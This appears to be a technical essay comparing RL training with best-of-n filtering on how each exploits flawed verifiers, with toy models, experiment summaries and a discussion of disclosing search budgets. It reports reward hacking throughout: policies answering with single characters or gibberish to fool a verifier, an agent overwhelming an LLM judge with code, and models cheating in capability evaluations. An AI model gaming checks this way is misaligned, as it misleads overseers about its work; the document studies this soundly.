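The argument took place under a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In the post, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck (2022) wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) didn't seem worse than prompting or filtering for getting a model to use its capabilities helpfully. Filtering here means leaving the model unchanged and keeping only its high-scoring outputs, as best-of-n does.

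A commenter called davidad disagreed. Human raters make systematic errors, such as preferring an impressive but invented answer to "I don't know". In ordinary text, looking well reasoned correlates with being coherent and consistent with known facts, and a model that has learned to predict text keeps some of that correlation. Reinforcement learning optimizes what raters see, which can break the correlation, while filtering preserves it. Outputs that pass the filter are therefore more likely to have the qualities raters thought they were choosing.

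Buck replied that training with a KL penalty ends at the base distribution with highly rated answers given more weight, which didn't seem to cause more of this problem than best-of-n. Buck was not fully satisfied with an argument that depends on the penalty and later narrowed the claim. There is no general reason to expect training to do worse than best-of-n at a given score, because the comparison depends on how the score and true quality vary together.

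The KL penalty reassured davidad only slightly. Developers choose how much weight it gets in the reward. A tiny weight gives no protection, and with a huge one the model hardly responds to feedback. Another commenter, LawrenceC, answered that filtering has the same trade-off, since a user who insists on a very high score runs into the same verifier errors.

### A toy model in which training loses the truth

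Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built an example in which training does worse. A model has three submodules. A tries to be true and persuasive, B tries to be true without affecting persuasiveness, and C tries to be persuasive without affecting truth. Their outputs a, b and c are normally distributed with means μA, μB and μC. The model combines them with weights α, β and γ, which sum to 1:

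truth T = αa + βb, persuasiveness P = αa + γc.

The overseer can measure only persuasiveness. Filtering for outputs with persuasiveness p gives an average truth of

αμA + βμB + (p − αμA − γμC) / (1 + (γσC/ασA)²),

where σA and σC are the standard deviations of a and c. This rises with p, so filtering harder gives more truth. Training changes the weights instead. If μC is larger than μA, the best policy for persuasiveness puts all the weight on C, and average truth falls to 0. If μA is larger, the same training puts all the weight on A, and truth averages μA.

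For example, suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, μA and μB are 2, μC is 4, and every standard deviation is 1.

| | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Base outputs filtered at persuasiveness 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Model trained for persuasiveness | 4 | 0 |

About one base output in 430 reaches a persuasiveness of 4. One trained output therefore does about as well on the measured score as the best of hundreds of base outputs, but its average truth is lower than a single base output's.

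Marks estimated that when μC is large, filtering needs roughly exp(μC²) outputs to match the trained model's persuasiveness. At μC = 4 this gives about 9 million, although one in 430 base outputs in the example reaches the trained model's average, so the formula is useful only for showing how fast the number grows. If μC doubles to 8, the share falls to about one in 1.3 trillion, so nobody could carry out the filtering equivalent to strong training.

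Paul Christiano objected that the example assumes its conclusion. Because the weights must sum to 1, this model can't become more truthful and more persuasive at once, whereas filtering can find outputs that are both. He argued that with a KL penalty, training and filtering could differ only because of a limit like this on what the model can do. Without a penalty, the result depends on the details of gradient descent, although the two methods seemed quite similar in practice.

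Marks attributed the limit instead to what the network can represent. A network that can only combine three fixed distributions couldn't reproduce the filtered distribution even with unrestricted weights, and real networks may not be able to reproduce the penalised optimum well either. But Marks also gave the example little weight, because best-of-n does run into misleading scores in practice and the toy model can't show that.

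Erik Jenner gave a simpler version, in which two quantities, X and Y, have a correlation of 0.5. Among 1,000 sampled pairs, the one with the highest X has an X about 3.2 standard deviations above average and a Y about 1.6 above. Training might instead reach the same X by raising its average by 3.2 standard deviations without changing Y.

Jenner suggested that filtering may look safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match a trained model's ratings. Rohin Shah expected filtering to have more trouble at extreme scores, because it has to pick ever stranger outputs, while training can change how the model produces its outputs. LawrenceC pointed out that reinforcement learning often finds outputs that are 30 or more nats less probable under the base model. Matching 30 nats with best-of-n would take about 10 trillion samples, and LawrenceC didn't think the result would clearly be safe.

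### One sentence with a huge reward

LawrenceC also gave a case where the KL penalty fails. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, or one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. About 10,000 of the ordinary sentences have a reward above 99, so a filter that keeps only sentences above 99 returns the adversarial one about one time in 10,000.

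Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each sentence's probability by exp(reward/β). β must be at least about 7,200 to keep the adversarial sentence to at most half of the model's outputs. At that value, the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to 50.1. Any weaker penalty makes the adversarial sentence the most common output by far, so no value of β gives the filter's result.

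The example requires a very large reward for one output, and LawrenceC noted that capping the reward would remove the problem. A pass/fail verifier already caps it, because a hack earns the same reward as a correct answer. For RLVR, the more relevant worry is therefore Marks and Jenner's, that training changes how often the model produces hacks relative to correct answers.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments

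Buck cited the main experimental evidence available at the time, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied learned reward models of the kind used with human feedback. Because human labels are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, which the team used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised GPT-3-series models against a proxy, with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

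With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d),

with separate constants α and β for each method. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the distance where it peaks. Under the reinforcement learning formula, this happens at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with n = 60,000.

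At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning had improved less than best-of-n and had also over-optimised the proxy less. This doesn't make it safer, because it needed far more KL divergence to reach the same proxy score. Best-of-n's divergence grows roughly with ln n, while reinforcement learning's grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small but well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

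Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, then reached a higher peak gold score. Buck cited this result against the claim that training is much worse than filtering. However, the KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like early stopping. That weakens an argument for training that relies on the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings.

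These experiments are now mainly of historical interest for RLVR, because their rewards were graded scores from neural networks and their policies had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy actively and cautioned against extrapolating to models that can. A gold model also can't test the gap that most concerned davidad, between what a rater quickly approves and what a group of people would conclude after unlimited deliberation.

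### How the hacked share changes during training

Moya and colleagues analyse pass/fail verifiers directly. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and they model training as small, exact steps that raise the average reward. Such steps always raise the pass rate, but the hacked share can move either way. Two effects determine its direction:

- Hack bias: hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. This always pushes the hacked share up, and more strongly as it grows.
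- Leakage: an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct answers. This can push the hacked share up or down.

For a table whose only outputs are one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, their condition means that the hacked share grows if the hack is more common than the correct answer and shrinks if it is less common. A neural network is less predictable because updating one answer changes others.

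In one of their tests on a language model, the hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8% as correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These figures imply that the verifier accepted about 70% of outputs at the start and nearly all at the end. If the hacked share had been 56.2% on every question, best-of-n from the starting model would have kept it there, and about 44% of answers would have been correct once nearly all passed. The trained model got only 2.2% correct, far fewer than best-of-n should have at the same pass rate, though the hacked share probably varied between questions.

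Moya and colleagues prove that the full record of training, including every output, reward and gradient, has the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot detect hacks, and no correction based only on it can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Measuring an exchange rate for hacks thus requires separate information about which answers are right. In their experiments, labels for only some of the accepted answers were enough for a correction that reduced hacks and increased correctness.

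*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models on long answers that a language model grades against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger graders checked the criteria for which each model had newly gained credit. The share of this credit that the panel judged wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. A stronger training verifier reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Credit counted as wrong only if the whole panel agreed, so the true shares are probably higher.

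A weak verifier doesn't always lead to hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model trained to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, while an exact check scored every explanation. When the reward depended only on the final decision, nearly every output soon passed, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. The exact score drifted slightly, from 0.731 to 0.714. Best-of-n would also have had little to select on, so it and reinforcement learning would have behaved alike here.

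Training against the exact check raised the score to 0.871 on average over two runs. Other weakened verifiers did lead to hacking. One late explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision, because a list of nearly all the features is bound to include enough of them to determine it.

These results track models through training but include no best-of-n runs against the same flawed verifier. They show that the hacked share can rise a lot, but Moya and colleagues' figures allow only the rough comparison above.

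### The judges in the image study

The human labels in Bhatnagar's image study show which errors by the two automatic judges favour training and which favour selection. The detector judge resembles the training reward, and the vision-language judge resembles the selector. The table compares one image from the trained model with the selector's pick from 16 images from the base model. Its last column is calculated from the human labels and the pass rates.

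| Judge and image | Correct images passed | Wrong images passed | Wrong share of passed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, best-of-16 | 78.9% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| Detector, trained model | 89.7% | 9.4% | 3.2% |
| Vision-language model, best-of-16 | 95.0% | 34.7% | 13.3% |
| Vision-language model, trained model | 95.0% | 18.8% | 5.9% |

The vision-language judge accepted almost the same proportion of images from both methods, 77.1% for best-of-16 and 76.6% for the trained model. But more than twice as many of the accepted best-of-16 images were wrong. According to Bhatnagar, this is because the selector had preferred each best-of-16 image to 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to be wrong in ways that vision-language models overlook. In a second human check, the judge accepted 40.9% of the wrong best-of-16 images and 6.7% of the wrong images from the trained model, and a stricter threshold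 barely changed this.

The detector erred in the other direction, rejecting more of the correct images from best-of-16 than from the trained model. Most of the difference came from prompts that specify colours, where the detector judge used the same colour classifier as the training reward. Using a classifier trained elsewhere didn't remove the unevenness, so the shared classifier can't be the whole cause. The training reward itself was even more uneven. On prompts with objects it can recognise, it passed 61.8% of the correct images selected by best-of-16 and 85.6% of the correct images from the trained model.

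Training thus made correct images easier for a detector to recognise, whereas selection picked wrong images that a vision-language model accepts more easily. The training reward passed 8.8% of the trained model's wrong images and 13.2% of the wrong images picked by selection, so the trained model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the reward's errors. About 85% of the gain in log-odds on the reward also appeared under the study's independent judges.

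Most of the study used different programs as the selector and the reward, so it can't show which method exploits the same check more. Bhatnagar came closer to testing this on the 258 prompts with recognisable objects by also using the training reward as the selector. Best-of-16 was then correct for 43.2% of these prompts, compared with 54.6% for one image from the trained model and 67.0% for best-of-16 with a perfect selector. Training did better than sampling with the same imperfect check, possibly because one selector mistake decides the result for a prompt, while training averages over many images.

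A single image from another public model, trained without the KL penalty, was correct for 58.1% of all 398 prompts, about 10 points lower than for the model trained with the penalty. This fits Buck's view that the penalty matters, but the two runs may also have differed in length or other settings.

### A flaw that the base model almost never finds

Hacks in these studies were common enough to count, but a rare flaw in the verifier could have a much larger exchange rate. Suppose some output fools the verifier on every question, and the base model writes it once per million samples. The table shows the chance of sampling it at least once.

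| Outputs checked | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 800 | 0.08% |
| 512,000 | 40% |
| 5.3 million | 99.5% |

A user who makes 800 attempts will almost certainly never hit the flaw. A training run that checks 512 outputs at each of 1,000 steps checks 512,000 in total and has a 40% chance of hitting it at least once. DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero checked about 5.3 million outputs, and a run of that size would almost certainly hit a flaw this rare at least once.

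If training then makes the policy use the flaw half the time, the number of base samples with the same chance of including it is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 693,000.

One trained output would be worth 693,000 base outputs for finding the flaw, even if it were worth only three or four for finding correct answers. Converting the trained model's attempts into base samples using the rate for correct answers would underestimate its chance of fooling the verifier by a factor of more than 100,000.

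The calculation assumes that the flaw works on every training question. If it worked on only one of 50,000 questions, a run of 512,000 checks would try that question about ten times and have a 0.001% chance of a hit. The calculation also assumes that the base model's rate holds throughout training, although training changes the model from the first step.

The last step is the least certain, because a single rewarded hit may not be reinforced enough to spread. The hit has no effect on the update if every other output in the group also passes, and the update may be small even if the hit is the only pass. Suppose each hit multiplies the flaw's probability by a fixed factor and nothing else changes it. The probability then takes about 1.1 million checks on average to reach 50% if the factor is 10, 2 million if it is 2, and 6 million if it is 1.2. Updates on other questions could also lower the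 probability between hits. But a network shares its weights across questions, so a trick rewarded on one could spread to others much faster than in this calculation.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) may show such a flaw spreading. It describes training a policy on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the verifier. At each checkpoint, the larger model GPT-4o also scored outputs for 1,000 training questions. The two scores stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward pulled away, and GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of meaningless text. We would expect a sudden split like this if the policy first had to find the trick by chance, but a gradual build-up could look similar. With the other verifiers tested, the training reward stayed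 close to GPT-4o's score.

Training can also refine an exploit after the agent finds it. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports an agent that learned to put increasingly complex code into the text it submitted. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged part of each task, and the judge accepted wrong results. A general check on the style of the agent's output stopped the exploit in later runs. Repeated sampling from a base model can't refine an exploit in this way because each sample is independent.

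### Cheating in capability measurements

Newer models also cheat in evaluations. METR, which tests AI systems on long tasks, reported in June 2026 that its time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is longer if cheated attempts count as successes than if they count as failures. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

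The finding shows that cheating was common enough to affect a headline measure of ability. It doesn't show whether training exploits verifier errors more than sampling does, because METR has no matching result for the model before its reinforcement learning. That base model might have succeeded less often overall, but with the same share of its successes being cheats. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the base model on the same tasks, with n large enough that best-of-n passed as often as one attempt by the trained model, and then compare the share of passes that were cheats.

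## What a stated search budget leaves out when the proposer was trained

A search budget gives the number of candidates but not how likely each one is to pass, and training changes that likelihood. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a later model had outscored an earlier one on the same olympiad problems with about a tenth as many samples or fewer. The later model used fewer samples to solve the problems, but much of its search may have happened during training.

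### What the limits apply to

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives several of OpenAI's limits and those of AlphaCode, an earlier DeepMind programming system. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) covers a newer competition system.

| System and test | Candidates generated per problem | Candidates submitted per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, competition programming | up to 1,000,000 | 10 |
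| o3, Codeforces contests | 1,162 | 10 |
| OpenAI's models, SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 5 | 5 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, ICPC World Finals 2025 | up to 1,000 | those left after filtering |

The limit of ten submissions on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, approximates the conditions human contestants face. The match isn't exact, because contestants see only preliminary test results during a contest, while OpenAI ran each submission against the full set of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, giving every model five tries makes their scores comparable. Neither limit is meant to measure how much search went into an answer.

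A limit on submissions can leave out much of the search behind a result. On one Codeforces problem, only 6 of o3's 1,162 samples were correct. Ten submissions picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, and an even chance would have required about 130. OpenAI ranked the samples with a learned scoring function, and the first submission solved the problem.

Candidates aren't always independent either. On the 2025 informatics olympiad, Nemotron-Cascade 2 worked in up to 50 rounds per subtask, with at most 40 outputs per round, and reached a gold-medal score within 2,000 outputs. Because later rounds build on earlier ones, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n doesn't apply to those outputs.

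### Limits meant as safety guarantees

Some safety proposals limit search to stop a system from finding harmful outputs that score well on an imperfect measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* (2015) introduces one of these, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. It starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, and picks at random from the top 10% instead of taking the best. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the original distribution, or 100 times if it picks from the top 1%.

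Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so a cap on n limits how much the search can raise the rate of harmful outputs. If a base model writes a harmful output that passes the check once in a million samples, best-of-100 returns one on at most one question in 10,000. If training has raised the rate to one in a thousand, the stated budget is still 100 attempts, but those attempts include such an output on 9.5% of questions.

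The guarantee depends on the distribution that supplies the candidates, as MIRI acknowledges. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where "trusted" distributions come from. A model trained only to predict human text is a plausible choice. A model trained against a verifier is a worse one, because its training has already favoured whatever the verifier accepts. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. At a risk of one in 10,000 per question, the chance of at least one harmful output over 10,000 questions is 63%.

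Another proposal keeps a checker out of training. In an example from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, 90% of developers' training ideas produce a misaligned AI. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developers keep training new AIs from randomly chosen ideas until one passes, that AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, because 9% of AIs are aligned and pass, and 9% are misaligned and pass. If they train against the test instead, the chance is about 10% by the post's estimate, because a misaligned AI can easily learn to pass.

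The 50% follows from the setup, but the 10% is a judgment about how training behaves. The setup also assumes that earlier test results don't influence the next idea, whereas developers normally use validation scores to choose what to try next. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same forum, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment. For a search budget, this means keeping the final check out of training helps less if training used a similar one.

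### The 2024 olympiad results

OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further reinforcement learning on code, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Contestants could submit up to 50 solutions per problem. o1-ioi generated 10,000 solutions for each subtask, although one passage of the paper gives 10,000 per problem. It then grouped programs that behaved identically on test inputs it had written, ranked the groups and chose what to submit.

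OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, drawing 1,024 samples per problem and submitting the 50 that had used the most compute.

| System | Samples generated | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 50 | at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 50 | grouping and ranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 |
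| o3 | 1,024 per problem | 50 | most compute used | 395.64 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360. People online have summarised the result as o3 with 50 submissions beating o1 with 10,000. That is roughly right for submissions, which differ by a factor of 200, but o3's 50 submissions came from 1,024 samples. If o1-ioi drew 10,000 samples per problem, it drew about ten times as many as o3. If it drew 10,000 per subtask, it drew nearly fifty times as many on a problem with five subtasks.

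OpenAI attributes o3's result to large-scale reinforcement learning, but comparing o3 with o1-ioi can't isolate the effect of that training. OpenAI trained o1-ioi from o1, and the paper doesn't identify o3's base model, which may be different. The version of o3 tested on the olympiad also had more recent training data, though OpenAI found no sign that the olympiad problems were in it.

A count of o3's samples leaves out the search it does within each one. o3 often writes a slow but simple program and compares its output with that of a faster one, which replaces part of the checking that o1-ioi did across samples.

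Nesov, a commenter in an online discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper, tried to convert both results into base-model samples. The conversion assumes that each base model overtakes its trained version at about 200 samples. From the shape of Yue and colleagues' curves, Nesov guessed that 10,000 samples from o1 might be worth about 400 from its base model, and 50 from o3 about 100 from its own. On these guesses, the 200-fold difference in samples shrinks to fourfold, which a better base model could explain.

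These numbers are speculative because nobody has published such curves for o1 or o3. Nesov also treated o3's 50 submissions as 50 samples, although OpenAI's rule picked them from 1,024. With perfect selection, the 50 would be as good as all 1,024, which under the same assumptions are worth between 200 and 400 base samples. o3's result would then correspond to between 100 and 400 base samples, depending on how well the rule picked the submissions.

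Still, the conversion shows that a fixed ratio of base outputs to o1 outputs can be badly wrong. If one o1 output matched eight base outputs at every number of attempts, 10,000 o1 outputs would match 80,000 base outputs, not the 400 that the conversion gives.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a budget statement allows 100 attempts per question, and one output from the trained model is worth eight from the base model. Suppose also that training ran for 1,000 steps, and that each step sampled 8 answers to each of 128 prompts, which required 1,024 verifier calls per step.

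| Count | Value | What it bounds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at use | 100 | How much selection adds to the trained model's own rates | Omits how training changed those rates |
| Attempts times the exchange rate | 800 | The chance of solving a question on which the rate is 8 | Gives wrong answers for a mixture of questions, and for verifier errors |
| All verifier calls | 1,024,100 | The number of chances to hit a flaw in the verifier | Doesn't measure search on the question at hand |
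| KL divergence from a named base model | Measured in nats | The average change in the model's outputs | A small value can hide a huge rise in one rare output |

### Multiplying by an exchange rate

For a single question and independent attempts, the multiplication is exact. Let p be the base model's pass rate and q the trained model's. An exchange rate of 8 means that 1 − q = (1 − p)^8, so 100 trained outputs all fail with probability

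(1 − q)^100 = (1 − p)^800.

The probability that 100 trained outputs all fail equals the probability that 800 base outputs all fail. If the base model's success rate per output, p, is 0.1%, the trained model's rate, q, is about 0.8%, and 100 trained outputs or 800 base outputs each have a 55% chance of including at least one success.

Converting a trained model's average pass rate into an equivalent number of base-model outputs doesn't show which questions training helped. Suppose the base model passes half of a benchmark's questions 5% of the time and the other half 0.5% of the time. With 8 outputs per question, it gets at least one passing output on 18.8% of questions on average. Two trained models could both have an average pass rate of 18.8%, and so both be equivalent to 8 base-model outputs, even though training helped them on different questions.

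| Where training helped | Trained pass rate, easier half | Trained pass rate, harder half | Base outputs equal to 1 trained output | Base outputs equal to 100 trained outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half only | 37.1% | 0.5% | 8 | about 100 |
| Harder half only | 5% | 32.6% | 8 | about 1,020 |

The estimate of 800 is eight times too high for one model and too low for the other. An evaluator who knows only the average pass rates can't tell which error applies.

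Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give a more general reason for the mismatch. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over a benchmark, however, success often improves much more slowly:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

with constants a and b for each model and benchmark. They trace this to a small share of problems with extremely low success rates, which remain unsolved long after the others. A smaller b means that more of the problems are nearly impossible for the model. They confirmed both patterns with Pythia language models on 128 competition mathematics problems and with attempts to make several chat models answer harmful requests.

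Their formula shows when a fixed exchange rate can hold. If the base model has constants a and b and the trained model has a′ and b′, then k trained outputs match

n = (a/a′)^(1/b) · k^(b′/b)

base outputs. The ratio n/k is the same at every k only if b and b′ are equal. Suppose that one trained output is worth 8 base outputs and b′/b is 0.8, because training has made some hard problems harder still. Then 100 trained outputs are worth about 320 base outputs, and the base model catches up at 32,768. Real curves follow the formula only approximately, and not at all when a model can solve every problem within the attempts allowed, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when Llama 3 8B eventually complied with every harmful request.

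### Counting the verifier calls in training

In the example, training made about a million verifier calls, 10,000 times the 100 attempts at use. But training may have spread those calls over 50,000 questions, about 20 each, and probably none were on the question a user now asks, so adding them to the 100 doesn't give the amount of search behind the answer.

The total is more useful for estimating whether training could have found a rare flaw in the verifier, though even there it is only a count of the opportunities to find one.

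The total number of verifier calls can greatly understate a proposer's skill. Repeated rounds of best-of-n multiply the effective n, and practice on single steps can make a long chain of steps thousands of times more likely to succeed. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also benefits from the verifier calls in R1's training, even though the model's own training record doesn't include them.

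It also matters which verifier was called, because calls to the check that enforces the budget are chances to learn that check's errors, while calls to an unrelated check mostly aren't. The filter-only proposal relies on developers never training on the final check or using it to choose between versions of a model, so that the attempts made when the model is used include every call to the check.

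### KL divergence from a named base model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measure the budget as KL divergence from a reference policy, which doesn't require counting attempts. They trained small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model, which stood in for the true reward. They optimised against the small models either with best-of-n or by reweighting the policy towards high-reward outputs. One formula predicted the true reward from the KL budget with an R² of 97% to 99% for both methods.

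That is good evidence for learned reward models and for methods that reweight the policy accurately. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a network's weights uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n does.

KL divergence also can't be converted back into a number of samples. In Beirami and colleagues' example with one good and one bad output, best-of-10 and best-of-1,000 both have a divergence of 0.69 nats.

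The bound is very loose for rare harmful outputs. The formula for the KL divergence of pass/fail selection also gives the least divergence needed to raise a single output's probability from p to q. A limit of 1 nat therefore allows a rise from 1 in a million to 9.5%, and a limit of 5 nats allows a rise to 41%. Best-of-16 on a question with a 5% pass rate has a divergence of about 1 nat, yet it can raise that output's probability to at most 16 in a million. Two methods with the same KL divergence can differ by a factor of thousands in how often they produce a particular harmful output.

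A limit on how much any output's probability can increase would give the stronger guarantee that quantilizers and best-of-n have. But this limit is hard to verify for a trained network because nobody can check every possible output of a language model.

A KL figure also needs a stated reference model. DeepSeek updated the reference model during R1-Zero's training, so the KL divergence from the latest reference could be small even if the divergence from DeepSeek-V3-Base was large. Averaging KL over many prompts can hide a large change on a few of them.

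### What repeated failure permits

Evaluators sometimes find no base-model success at all. After 1,024 independent failures, the base model's success rate is below about 0.29% with 95% confidence, because a rate that high would produce at least one success 95% of the time. If the trained model solves the same problem 92% of the time, one trained output is worth at least

n = ln(1 − 0.92) / ln(1 − 0.0029) ≈ 860

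base outputs. The data set no upper limit. If the true base rate is 1 in a million, the number is about 2.5 million, and if the base model can't solve the problem at all, no number of samples is enough.

Bhatnagar's base model never solved ten of the prompts, most of them about position. These ten are close to this case. The trained model's success rate on position prompts in general is about 92%, but it is probably lower on these ten because they were unusually hard. If it were 10%, the lower bound would be only 36.

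The bound also grows in proportion to the number of failures the evaluator records. At a trained success rate of 92%, it is about 0.84 times that number, or roughly 108 after 128 failures and 6,900 after 8,192. A reported value of "at least 860" therefore mostly reflects when the evaluator stopped sampling.

Choosing problems because the base model failed on them weakens the bound further. If the base model succeeded 0.29% of the time on each of 20 problems, we would expect it to fail all 1,024 attempts on about one of them. An evaluator who reported only that problem would wrongly conclude that the model's success rate on it was below 0.29%.

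### What a budget statement would need to disclose

Whether training history matters depends partly on the purpose of the limit. The olympiad's limit of 50 submissions gives every contestant the same access to the official grader, and contestants may train as much as they like beforehand. But the same limit gives much less assurance that a system hasn't exploited a flawed check.

One position is that a corrected count remains useful where training mostly reweights what the base model could already do, as in the many comparisons where base models caught up. On this view, an evaluator can convert the budget into base samples if the statement includes:

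- the exact base model, with its prompt and sampling settings
- the pass@k curves of both models on the same kinds of question, extending at least as far as the converted budget
- separate exchange rates for different kinds of question, with the highest one as well as the average
- the selector, since a rate for a perfect selector may be far too low for one that people can run
- the average length of each model's outputs and the number of checks made within each output
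- the share of accepted outputs that were wrong, for each model.

The opposing position is that a count says little without the training history. Exchange rates for correct answers don't carry over to verifier errors, and a guarantee relative to the trained model is weak if training has already made bad outputs common. A statement would then also need to give:

- the verifiers that supplied the training reward, and whether they included the one that now checks the answers
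- the number of outputs scored in training, and roughly how many per question
- any other models whose outputs supplied training data, with their own training history
- the exploits that developers found during training, and how they responded
- whether developers used the final check to choose between training runs or checkpoints.

The first position fits ordinary questions that the base model solves fairly often, because evaluators can measure the conversion rate directly. It is much weaker for long chains of steps and rare verifier errors, where the base model may produce no successes. If developers released the base model, outsiders could check a claimed conversion rate, but they would still depend on the developers for most of the training history.
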